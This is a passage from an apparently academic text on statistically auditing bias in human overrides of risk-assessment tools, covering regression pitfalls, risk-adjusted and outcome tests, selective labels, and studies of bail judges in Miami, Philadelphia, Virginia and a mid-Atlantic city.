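Testing many reviewers separately also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 40 unbiased judges at the usual 5% level, about two will fail by chance. Tang and colleagues combine their certification test with a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups.

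An auditor can average the gaps at different scores, giving more weight to scores with more cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes code that does this for the action log of an example AI agent that guesses people's gender. The code calculates the raw gap in adverse actions, then the gap within each tenth of the risk distribution, and then the weighted average. According to the text, the calculation can detect a disparity but can't show whether the agent used its guess directly or relied on a correlated fact. Human reviewers' logs have the same limitation.

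### Regression on the recorded facts

An auditor who wants to rule out other explanations usually turns to regression, which estimates how group membership relates to overrides while holding the score and other facts fixed. For people with a release recommendation, the equation might be

log odds of a harsh override = *α* + *θ* × (1 if in group A) + *f*(*S*) + *γX*

*X* stands for the recorded facts, such as the charge and earlier convictions, *γ* for their weights and *f* for the effect of the score. If *θ* is zero, people from groups A and B with the same score and recorded facts have the same chance of a harsh override. If *θ* is 0.7, the odds are about twice as high for A, because *e* to the power 0.7 is about 2.

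This test comes closest to the definition that requires no direct effect of group membership, and lawyers use it as evidence of disparate treatment. The test assumes that the record includes everything relevant that the reviewers saw, and that the recorded facts are not themselves biased.

To see what happens when the record is incomplete, suppose some people with low scores behaved threateningly during their arrest. This is true of 20% of such people in A and 10% in B. Reviewers detain 50% of the people who did this and 5% of those who did not, whatever their group. The harsh override rates are

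A: 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5% = 14%

B: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5% = 9.5%

These are the rates in the earlier example, and they arise without anyone being treated differently because of their group. If the log omits the behaviour, a regression will attribute the 4.5-point gap to group membership, an error called *omitted-variable bias*.

Omitted facts can also hide bias. Suppose 10% of people in group A and 20% in group B behaved threateningly. Reviewers detain half of those people in both groups, but among people who did not behave threateningly, they detain 10% in A and 5% in B. The overall detention rate is 14% in both groups, so an auditor who can't see the behaviour finds no gap.

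Recording more facts and controlling for all of them can still miss bias if the records themselves are biased. Suppose that 10% of people in each group behaved threateningly, but police officers described ordinary nervousness in A as a threat, so they noted threatening behaviour for 20% of people in A and 10% in B. Reviewers again detain 50% of people with such a note and 5% of those without. The log is identical to the one in which the behaviour really was twice as common in A. A regression that controls for the note finds no effect of group, although someone in A is more likely to be detained than someone in B who behaved the same way.

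| | Gap without controlling for the note | Gap after controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is twice as common in A | 4.5 points (misleading) | 0 (correct) |
| Police write it down too readily for A | 4.5 points (correct) | 0 (misleading) |

The auditor needs evidence about how the notes were produced, such as video of the arrests, and about who wrote them. If the police wrote them, the reviewers may have acted in good faith on biased information. If the reviewers wrote them after deciding, the notes are partly a result of the overrides and can't independently explain them.

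*Included-variable bias* is the error of controlling for a variable through which the disparity arises. The term comes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who illustrated the problem with *Griggs*, a case in which a company required a diploma for promotion. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white employees with the same diploma status, and so would not have detected the harm the requirement caused.

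*Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, gives a simplified version of the case in which the size of the error can be calculated. Half of the employees are Black, half have a diploma, and the correlation between being Black and having a diploma is *ρ*. Only people with a diploma can be promoted, and their chance rises steadily with experience, from 0 to 100%. After controlling for experience, the gap in promotion rates is *ρ*/2. If *ρ* is −0.4, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma, and their promotion rates are 15% and 35%, a gap of 20 points. After controlling for the diploma, the gap is zero.

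An auditor who uses too few controls will blame reviewers for differences between cases, and one who uses too many will excuse reviewers who rely on biased or irrelevant facts. Always adding controls or always leaving them out therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Controlling for estimated risk alone, as Jung and colleagues did with the New York police stops, avoids the need to choose among the controls. For bail, the procedure starts with people whom judges released, because their outcomes are known. A model estimates each person's chance of failing from the facts and group membership:

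*μ* = Pr(*Y\** = 1 | *X*, *G*)

The auditor applies the model to everyone, including people in detention, and then fits

log odds of detention = *θ* × (1 if in group A) + *g*(*μ*)

where *g* is a flexible function of the risk. To study harsh overrides, the auditor limits this step to people with a release recommendation. The test serves the definition in which people with the same probability of failing receive the same decision, and Jung and colleagues intend it as a measure of disparate impact.

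Facts now count only to the extent that they predict failure, which helps with the arrest notes. Suppose 60% of people who really behaved threateningly would fail if released, and 20% of everyone else would. If the notes are accurate, people with a note have a 60% risk in both groups, and reviewers who detain half of them treat equal risks equally. If half of the notes about A are wrong and the notes about B are accurate, people in A with a note have an average risk of only 40%, which the model can learn from those whom the judges released. The regression can then show that reviewers detain half of the people with notes in each group, even though the average risk is 40% in A and 60% in B.

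This works only if judges released some people with the same recorded facts as those they detained, and if the two groups would fail equally often when released. Jung and colleagues call the second condition *ignorability*, meaning that among people with the same recorded facts, the decision carries no further information about the outcome.

An auditor without outcome data has only the tool's score to estimate risk. The test then compares groups at equal scores, so it is no more reliable than the score.

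In the New York police data, a *frisk* is a quick pat-down of outer clothing, which the law permits if an officer suspects a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The three methods give these odds of a frisk, relative to white pedestrians:

| Method | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
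| Control for all recorded facts | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Control for estimated risk | About 2.0 | About 1.9 |

Controlling for risk made the gap larger than in the raw data because, among the people officers stopped, white people were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%) than Black people (1.5%) or Hispanic people (1.7%). Controlling for everything made the gap smaller because officers' forms included details such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but hardly predict weapons.

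To check the method, Jung and colleagues simulated ten million stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The regression with every control correctly found no direct effect of race. The risk-adjusted regression, also correctly, found that Black and Hispanic people had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that white people at equal risk had. This gap arose because the simulated officers relied on facts that predicted weapons poorly. A risk-adjusted gap in overrides therefore shows that reviewers' decisions fell more heavily on one group than the estimated risk justified, but it can't show that reviewers considered group membership.

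The method also assumes that risk is the only proper reason for the decision. If judges may also consider whether a defendant cares for young children, an auditor could control for that separately, but doing so can reintroduce included-variable bias. In New York, controlling for police precinct and type of location reduced the gap for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6 and barely changed the gap for Black pedestrians.

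A single coefficient can hide differences between groups that reverse as risk rises. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk, but less often at high risk. If reviewers made harsh overrides more often for group A at low scores and for group B at high scores, the average gap might be zero even though some people in each group were treated worse than people with the same score in the other group. An auditor can avoid this by plotting override rates against risk for each group before summarising them.

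Police data suit this method better than most decision logs do. Officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk pedestrians, so outcomes were available at every level of risk. If a court detains nearly everyone with the highest score, there are few released people whose outcomes can be used to estimate that group's risk.

### A wrong or coarse score

When a test uses the tool's score in place of true risk, errors in the score can make a careful reviewer look biased, as with the judges discussed earlier who reportedly discount women's COMPAS scores. A judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would pass the test while holding women to a stricter standard.

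Jung and colleagues include group membership in their risk estimate for this reason. The choice is harder where the law forbids reviewers to consider group membership. An auditor who leaves it out compares reviewers' decisions with risk estimates based only on information they could lawfully use, but those estimates may be too high for one group and too low for the other. In the New York data, leaving out race hardly changed the estimated risks.

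Scores can also be wrong because of what the model was trained to predict. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that models for hiring and university admissions often learn from past human evaluations, because nobody has a direct measure of an applicant's quality. If earlier recruiters underrated group A, the model will too, and a recruiter who corrects for this will seem to favour A.

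An auditor can examine the score before using it to judge reviewers. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) find the smallest and largest gaps between groups among all models that predict about as well as an existing one. COMPAS had a larger gap between Black and white defendants than any comparably accurate model they considered. A model could therefore have had a smaller gap with about the same accuracy, though this doesn't prove that COMPAS scores were wrong for either group. When outcomes are missing for some people, the method relies on the same ignorability assumption as risk-adjusted regression, so unrecorded information that influenced past decisions can distort the results.

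Even when the score is accurate, a log that stores it only in broad bands can show different override rates for groups that reviewers treat alike. Suppose the log records a "low" band for scores 1 to 4, while reviewers read the whole file and can tell a 1 from a 4. They make harsh overrides for 5% of people with scores of 1 or 2 and 20% of people with scores of 3 or 4, regardless of group. If 60% of A's low band but only 30% of B's have a 3 or 4, the harsh override rates are 14% for A and 9.5% for B. The examples with threatening behaviour and unreliable police notes produced the same figures.

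Storing the exact score removes this source of error. If only score bands were kept, the auditor may be able to recalculate the score from the recorded facts. Dividing people into finer groups also helps, but it leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes every comparison less certain.

### Sensitivity analysis

The auditor can rarely prove that the log holds everything relevant, but can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how much a missing fact would have to matter to change the conclusion. If an unrecorded fact tripled the odds of a harsh override in both groups, it would have to be at least 31 percentage points more common in A than in B to explain the whole gap between 14% and 9.5%. For example, it could be present in 31% of A's cases and none of B's, or in 47% of A's and 12% of B's.

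Even if that seems unlikely, it isn't enough to conclude that the reviewers were biased. The threatening behaviour explained the same gap when it was only 10 points more common in A, because raising the chance of detention from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. The result depends heavily on how strong a missing fact the auditor considers plausible. Judges who override a low score because of a threat or a gang tattoo may well be responding to facts this strong.

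Jung and colleagues apply the idea to risk-adjusted regression, where a missing fact can distort both the decision and the estimated risk. They assume an unrecorded yes-or-no fact that raises the log odds of a frisk by *α* and the log odds of finding a weapon by *δ*. The fact can up to triple both odds and can have any frequency in each racial group. They recalculate the gap for many combinations of these values and report the smallest and largest results. Even with the values that shrink the gap most, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians with the same risk.

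They chose the limit of three by deleting 20 recorded facts about the circumstances of the stop from their simulated data, where they knew the true gap, and checking whether the range still contained that gap. The gap was well inside the range. The deletions changed the estimates less than one might expect, because a missing fact matters only if it is fairly common and related to race, risk and the decision all at once.

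The later version of the method replaces these quantities with one number, *ε*, which limits the average difference between people's estimated and true risks. Jung and colleagues search for the largest and smallest gaps possible when the true risks stay within this limit and match the outcomes of the people officers frisked. A single number is easier to explain to a judge or a policymaker. It also allows the estimates for a few people to be badly wrong, whereas some other methods limit the error for every individual and so produce very wide ranges.

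The results were less certain for some neighbourhoods than for the city as a whole. In the precincts where officers stopped the fewest white people, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could have reversed the direction of the gap, or hidden a gap about ten times larger than the one estimated. That error is large when the average risk is around 2%, but an auditor studying one courthouse or one team of caseworkers may face similar uncertainty.

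### What the missing outcomes allow

For definitions based on errors, missing outcomes limit what an auditor can conclude. In the example from the discussion of fairness definitions, reviewers release 600 of 1,000 people from A, of whom 120 fail, and 780 of 1,000 from B, of whom 102 fail. Suppose the auditor wants to know what share of harmless people are in detention. In A, 480 harmless people are free, and anywhere from none to all of the 400 people in detention may be harmless, so the share is between 0 and 45%. In B, the same calculation gives 0 to 24%.

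The true shares were 31% and 17%, but the auditor can't know this. The log is consistent with reviewers wrongly detaining many people from A and nobody from B, and also with the reverse. These *bounds* are trustworthy because they assume nothing about why reviewers detained anyone, but they are often too wide to settle the question.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to draw firmer conclusions about algorithms. The method measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in decision rates, which can be calculated without outcomes. With enough evidence, it can show that an existing algorithm could be improved whatever the missing outcomes are, and construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. If outcomes are missing at random among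 cases with the same recorded facts, the method can estimate the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness exactly. Liu and colleagues are still developing software and applications to real data. An auditor could use the method to question a tool's recommendations, but it doesn't test whether the people who override them are biased.

Comparing only people with known outcomes can miss a disparity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't imply a gap of zero in the whole population. For example, accepted borrowers from two groups could repay at the same rate even though the lender turned away far more good borrowers from one group. If the gap is defined as the difference between the groups in the share of good borrowers accepted, it is always zero among accepted people, because the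 lender has accepted all of them.

Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions introduces a different error. For base rates, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

estimated gap = true gap + (*r*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub>)

where *r* is the share of each group with no known outcome and *e* is the average error in predictions about them. Suppose the model understates detained people's risk by 10 points in both groups, perhaps because judges kept the most dangerous ones in jail. With detention rates of 40% and 22%, the error is −0.04 + 0.022, so the estimated gap in base rates is 1.8 points too small. A model that is equally wrong about both groups still distorts the comparison, because reviewers detain more people from A.

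The formula can also guarantee a limit on the true gap. If the estimated gap and the error term are each no more than 2 points, the true gap is no more than 4. The auditor still has to limit the error for people whose outcomes nobody saw. Valdrighi and colleagues do this with data on similar people whom earlier versions of a policy accepted. This requires that some similar people were accepted and that decisions depend only on recorded facts.

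### Estimating errors without outcomes in Virginia

Auditors can estimate error rates even when the log has no outcomes, but they need stronger assumptions. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) covers 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia, between 2016 and 2019. Its data did not include missed court dates or new arrests. The state's pretrial tool recommended detention for 7% of the white defendants and 19% of the Black defendants. Judicial officers detained 45% and 59%, respectively, so they often overrode release recommendations.

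Hochstedler Webb and colleagues treat the recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of something nobody observed, which is whether the defendant would fail if released. Their model has three parts:

- The chance of failing depends on earlier missed court dates, unemployment, drug history and earlier violent arrests.
- The chance of a detention recommendation depends on whether the person would fail and on race.
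- The chance of detention depends on the recommendation, on whether the person would fail and on race.

A computer then searches for the values that best fit the observed pattern of facts, recommendations and decisions. Because the same pattern would fit if "would fail" and "would not fail" swapped places, the researchers also assume that the tool does better than chance. The model estimated that 17.9% of defendants would fail, with these rates by race:

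| Estimated rate | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention for people who would fail | 49.3% | 86.0% |
| Judges detain people who would fail | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| Judges detain people who would not fail | 39.7% | 51.4% |

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues conclude that both the tool and the judges made mistakes that disadvantaged Black defendants, and that the judges did so more. If the estimates are right, among defendants who would fail, white defendants were released more often, and among those who would not, Black defendants were jailed more often.

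The result depends on leaving race out of the first part of the model. If Black defendants were more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same four facts, perhaps because they had less money for transport, the model would treat that difference as an error by the tool or the judge. If they were less likely to miss court, the real bias would be larger than the estimate. An auditor can't tell from the log alone which is true.

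The model's hidden outcome also seems closer to the tool's own formula than to real behaviour. The tool already uses employment, drug use and criminal history. The model estimates that the tool wrongly recommends detention for only 0.4% of harmless people, which implies that about 97% of those it would detain would fail. Pretrial tools are rarely that accurate. In Calaveras County, even people who score 5 out of 6 for risk of missing court have only a 31% chance of missing it.

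The finding about judges relies less on the hidden outcome, since their raw detention rates already differed by 14.5 points and the estimated gap among harmless defendants is 11.7 points. But the model treats every decision as independent, although only 17 judicial officers made them. As in the example of the two judges, a strict officer with many Black defendants could produce part of the gap. Some of the finer estimates are also unstable. For example, the model estimates that judges detained 100% of Black defendants who would fail despite a release recommendation, with a very large standard error.

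Researchers could test the model against court records. Its estimates imply that only about 6% of the 952 people the judges released would miss court or face a new arrest. If the real figure is much higher, the estimated rates of wrongful detention would also need revising.

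## Testing for bias with outcomes and random assignment of cases

An auditor who knows whether released people came to court, or whether borrowers repaid, can judge reviewers by the results of their decisions. Becker's proposal to do this is known as the *outcome test*. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, trace it to Becker's insight that prejudice is costly, because a prejudiced lender turns down good loans.

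The test's advantage over regression on the recorded facts is that the auditor doesn't need to know everything the reviewers saw. If a loan officer refused people because of a useful fact missing from the log, the remaining loans should be safer.

### Why average outcomes mislead

The simplest version compares the average repayment rates of two groups. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain why this can fail. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, with these chances of repaying:

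| Chance of repaying | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 20 |
| 88% | 20 | 40 |
| 82% | 20 | 40 |

If the bank approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, 91% of the white borrowers and 87% of the Black borrowers repay. The bank seems more lenient toward Black applicants, although it applies the same standard to everyone.

Now suppose the bank requires an 85% chance of repayment from Black applicants only. It turns away 40 people it would have approved if they were white, and the repayment rate of Black borrowers rises to 90%. The two averages are almost equal, so comparing them gives little sign of the bank's double standard. Comparing the riskiest borrowers it accepted from each group would reveal it, since they repay 82% of the time in the white group and 88% in the Black group.

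Researchers studying police searches tried to get around this problem. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) argued that drivers respond to the chance of a search, so every driver of a given race ends up equally likely to carry contraband, and the average driver is as informative as the borderline one. Anwar and Fang (2006) instead compared officers of different races, which can show that some officers are more biased than others but not that all of them are biased. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) applied both approaches to bail, and neither detected bias against Black defendants. The first suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants, and the second found no bias because Black and white judges treated defendants similarly.

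### Borderline defendants in Miami and Philadelphia

*Quasi-random assignment* is one way to find the borderline cases. It means cases reach reviewers by rota or shift, so each reviewer sees comparable people. In Philadelphia, three bail judges worked consecutive eight-hour shifts. In Miami, trial judges took turns at weekend bail hearings. A defendant's judge therefore depended mostly on the time of the hearing.

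Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants, and the two judges' defendants are alike within each race. Because the lenient judge releases more people, any additional new arrests must come from the additional people released:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Additional releases | Additional arrests | Arrest rate of borderline people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
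| White | 700 released, 100 arrested again | 800 released, 124 arrested again | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Black | 700 released, 130 arrested again | 800 released, 132 arrested again | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The average arrest rate among the people the lenient judge released is slightly higher for Black defendants (16.5% against 15.5%). Among borderline defendants, the rate is far lower for Black defendants, which suggests that the judges held them to a stricter standard.

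Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found a similar pattern in about 256,000 cases. They measured each judge's leniency from the judge's other cases, separately for each race, and checked that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Release raised the chance of a new arrest by 23.6 percentage points for borderline white defendants and 1.4 points for borderline Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 points. Using a second method, which gave every judge equal weight, they estimated the gap at 23.1 points.

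The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The reported significance level implies a range of roughly 2 to 42 points for the first estimate. Most of the evidence comes from Miami, where the gap was about 25 points. The gap in Philadelphia was not statistically significant. Because Philadelphia had only seven judges, the differences in leniency between them were too wide to isolate borderline cases well.

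Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think inaccurate stereotypes are a more likely cause of the bias than hostility, and they suggest training and feedback as remedies. Black and white judges showed similar bias. In Miami, the gap was about 49 points among inexperienced judges, and smaller and not significant among experienced ones. Black defendants were somewhat over-represented among the riskiest people, which could lead a hurried judge to exaggerate the difference between the groups.

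An auditor could apply the same method to overrides. Among people recommended for release, judges who make fewer harsh overrides release additional people, and the auditor can compare how those people behave in each group.

### The assumption that reviewers rank cases alike

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release. Judges may set different thresholds but must rank defendants in the same order. Economists call this assumption *monotonicity*.

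Suppose instead that the lenient judge releases 150 people whom the strict judge would detain, and detains 50 whom the strict judge would release. The lenient judge still releases 100 more people in total. Suppose also that 20% of the 150 and 60% of the 50 would be arrested again if released. The lenient judge then adds 30 arrests and prevents 30. Because the lenient judge is better at spotting dangerous defendants, the calculation gives an arrest rate of 0% for borderline people, although 20% of the 150 were arrested again.

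Arnold, Dobbie and Yang tested for this by comparing people with the same recorded facts who were released by lenient and strict judges, and found no sign that lenient judges predicted better or worse. Differences in how judges use unrecorded information are harder to rule out. Their estimate for borderline Black defendants is also a little odd. If judges release people in order of risk, borderline defendants should be riskier than the average released person, yet their estimated rearrest rate was 1.4%, compared with about 18% for all defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang attribute this to judges' errors about Black defendants, but differences in judges' skill could also contribute.

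### One standard, different borderline defendants

Canay and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if an auditor knew the borderline outcomes perfectly. Their model has a judge release a defendant when

risk of misconduct ≤ the judge's tolerance for risk

Tolerance covers everything else that affects the decision, including the harm detention would do, the judge's prediction errors and any dislike of a group. The outcome test works if each judge has the same tolerance for everyone in a group. If tolerance also depends on facts the auditor can't see, the test can find bias where there is none, miss real bias, or show bias against the wrong group.

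Suppose a judge tolerates less risk from people with longer arrest records, whatever their race. Suppose also that police arrest Black people more readily, so that a record of a given length signals less risk for a Black defendant.

| Earlier arrests | Judge's tolerance | Risk if white | Risk if Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 22% | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 35% | 27% |

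The borderline white defendant has three prior arrests and a 25% risk, while the borderline Black defendant has four and a 22% risk. The outcome test would indicate bias against Black defendants, even though the judge's tolerance for risk depends only on the defendant's record. This problem is separate from infra-marginality because it does not depend on how many people of each race have long records.

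After reading an earlier version of this critique, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang changed their definition of bias in a *Correction Appendix* (2020). They had defined a biased judge as one who saw more benefit in releasing white defendants than observably identical Black defendants. Under the new definition, a biased judge sees more benefit in releasing the borderline white defendant than the borderline Black defendant, and the two may differ in other ways. The judge in the example is biased under the new definition but not the old one. Canay and colleagues object that a judge who is stricter with Black defendants at every length of record can still count as unbiased under the new definition.

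In *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (2021), Hull defends the test by narrowing what it is supposed to detect. Bias here means any departure from accurate statistical discrimination, so a gap between groups' outcomes in borderline cases can show that a judge isn't ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome the law cares about. In the example, the test correctly shows that the judge considers something besides risk, but it doesn't show hostility to Black defendants.

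Judges breach their duty if they consider anything besides risk where the law lets them weigh only risk, but considering other factors can be legitimate elsewhere. Even if each judge has a single risk tolerance for each group, the test can't distinguish dislike of a group from prediction errors that differ by race.

### Estimating the gap among people with equal true risk

The New York study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compares white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, instead of comparing borderline cases. This requires each group's base rate, which can't be calculated from the decision log.

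Random assignment helps to estimate the base rate. If one judge released everyone, the failure rate among that judge's defendants would be the base rate. Usually no judge does, but an auditor can plot each judge's failure rate against the judge's release rate and extend the line to full release.

In the earlier worked example, group A's true base rate was 30%. Suppose judges who release 60% of the group see 20% of those released fail, and judges who release 80% see 25% fail. A straight line through these two points reaches 30% at full release. With the base rate, the auditor can calculate error rates that the decision log alone could only place within wide bounds. If reviewers released 600 of 1,000 people and 120 failed, they released 120 of the 300 who would fail, or 40%. They also released 480 of the 700 who would not fail, so they detained about 31% of that group.

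Repeating this for group B gives the unwarranted gap of about 15 points reported earlier, this time without knowing which detained people were harmless.

Using this method in New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to judges' decisions and the rest to differences in risk. With a further model, they found both racial bias and statistical discrimination. They warn that passing an outcome test can't rule out every violation of discrimination law, because such tests miss statistical discrimination.

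The method is weakest where it extends the line beyond the release rates of the most lenient judges. If those judges release 95% of defendants, the estimate depends little on the shape of the extension, but if they release 70%, the auditor is guessing about the remaining 30%. The method assumes that the average relationship between release and failure continues in the same way beyond the observed rates, though it doesn't require judges to rank defendants alike.

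### Sixty-two judges compared with the tool

Angelova and colleagues used the same idea to study overrides directly. They asked whether judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who saw the tool's recommendations, did better than the tool would have done alone. The court ran day and night, and about 60 judges rotated through its shifts, so the researchers compared judges who heard cases at similar times.

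A strict judge will usually have fewer failures than a lenient one, so comparing raw failure rates would confuse strictness with skill. They therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate:

1. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score, plotted each judge's release rate and failure rate for them, and extended the line to full release. This estimated how many would fail if the tool released all of them. For people with a release recommendation, the answer was 13.8%. For all defendants, it was 14.7%.
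2. They repeated this at many score cut-offs, equivalent to releasing between about 70% and 100% of defendants, and joined the results into a curve of the tool's failure rate at each release rate.
3. They compared each judge's failure rate with the curve at the judge's own release rate. For example, the tool's failure rate is 13.8% when it releases 84.5% of defendants, so a judge who released that share and saw 16.2% fail would be 2.4 points worse than the tool.
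4. They adjusted for chance and estimated the share of judges who were truly worse than the tool.

A judge who differs from the tool only in preferring a different release rate would fall on the curve. A judge who ranks defendants better than the tool would fall below it, and one who ranks them worse would fall above it.

About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the tool, and overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing defendants by the tool's ranking, at the judges' own release rates, would prevent about 300 offences a year.

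The comparison with random release follows from arithmetic. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released failed. If 14.7% of all defendants would fail when released, only about 9% of those detained would have failed, so the judges were on average detaining safer people than they released. However, because only 17% of defendants were detained, a one-point error in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points. Releasing everyone would lower the failure rate among released people but raise total failures from about 13 per hundred defendants to about 15.

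The finding that most judges did worse than the tool holds up much better than the comparison with random release:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |

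Random assignment makes these conclusions possible. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the range narrowed to between 87% and 90%.

### Fairness and accuracy together

To test whether judges accepted more misconduct in return for smaller racial gaps, Angelova and colleagues estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the tool would have had at the same release rates, and the rest had larger ones.

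They then divided the judges into a weaker group, each at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool, and a stronger group of everyone else. Judges with smaller racial gaps were more likely to be in the stronger group. The relationship was statistically significant, but the size of a judge's racial gap explained only about 6% of the variation in group membership. There was no sign that the weaker judges were giving up accuracy for fairness.

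The stronger group's failure rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's on average, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. Most judges' overrides therefore seem to have harmed both accuracy and fairness. But a policy that forbade all overrides would also have stopped the few judges who improved both.

### What the better judges did differently

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. To test whether recorded facts explained the difference in results, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those facts. If the judges had made the predicted decisions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges actually did better than they would have with those decisions, and the weaker judges did worse. Angelova and colleagues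 infer that the difference comes mainly from private information, which the stronger judges used well but which added noise to the weaker judges' decisions.

The written reports give some idea of how stronger and weaker judges differ. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race, but the sample is small and the differences are only marginally significant.

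Better prediction may not fully explain the stronger judges' advantage. They set money bail about 10 points less often and required supervision about 13 points more often. They also required drug or alcohol treatment more often. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of their advantage came from the release conditions they set.

### Overreaction to a shocking case

Angelova and colleagues also examined how release decisions changed after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, so the case offered almost no information about the next defendants. Even so, the release rate of the judge who heard the case fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts and was back to normal by the fourth.

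The change mainly affected people with a release recommendation, whose risk of a harsh override rose by 5.2 points. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Only weaker judges reacted, though the difference between them and stronger judges was just marginally significant. Misconduct among released people hardly changed, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest benefit.

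An auditor who compared override rates by race would see some of these harsh overrides as a racial gap but would not learn what triggered them. If the date and judge were recorded for each case, the auditor could look for sudden changes after memorable events.

Elections may produce similar temporary changes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Following the tool more often therefore doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions. The pattern also fits the idea that recommendations matter more to judges when they fear blame.

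### Why the method can't grade individual judges

Angelova and colleagues caution that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to justify publishing a ranking of the judges or stopping the weaker ones from overriding. Judges averaged about 610 cases each, of which about 500 led to release. With a failure rate of 16%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That is larger than the average difference of 2.4 points between the judges and the tool, even before counting uncertainty in the tool's curve.

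Skill appears to persist. A judge who seemed one point worse than the tool in the first half of the data was, on average, 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the first estimate explained only 8% of the variation in the second, because both are so noisy. The groups are also rough, since a judge who is 85% likely to be worse than the tool falls below the 90% cutoff and is placed in the stronger group.

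The researchers found no easy substitute for outcome data. A judge's experience, race, gender, party and legal training did not significantly predict performance. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that is no basis for evaluating any one of them. The results are better suited to deciding whether a court needs training or limits on overrides than to disciplining a particular judge.

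### Randomising whether the judge sees the tool

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool, so the study compares judges assisted by it with the tool alone. The study can't show whether the judges would have made worse decisions without the tool. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addresses that question by randomising whether the judge in each case received the Public Safety Assessment report.

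*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, mentioned earlier for its measure of fairness, analysed just under 1,900 cases from the trial. Showing the judge the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. Some evidence suggested that it spared some women unnecessarily harsh decisions but led to harsher decisions for men with high scores. It therefore seemed to widen the gap between men and women, but had little effect on racial differences.

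The trial also lets an auditor compare accuracy without knowing what every detained person would have done. Suppose the judge sees the report for 1,000 defendants but not for another 1,000, and releases 620 harmless people in the first set and 600 in the second. Because cases are assigned randomly, both sets contain about the same number of harmless people, so the report must have prevented about 20 unnecessary detentions. The auditor can count failures among released people in each set directly.

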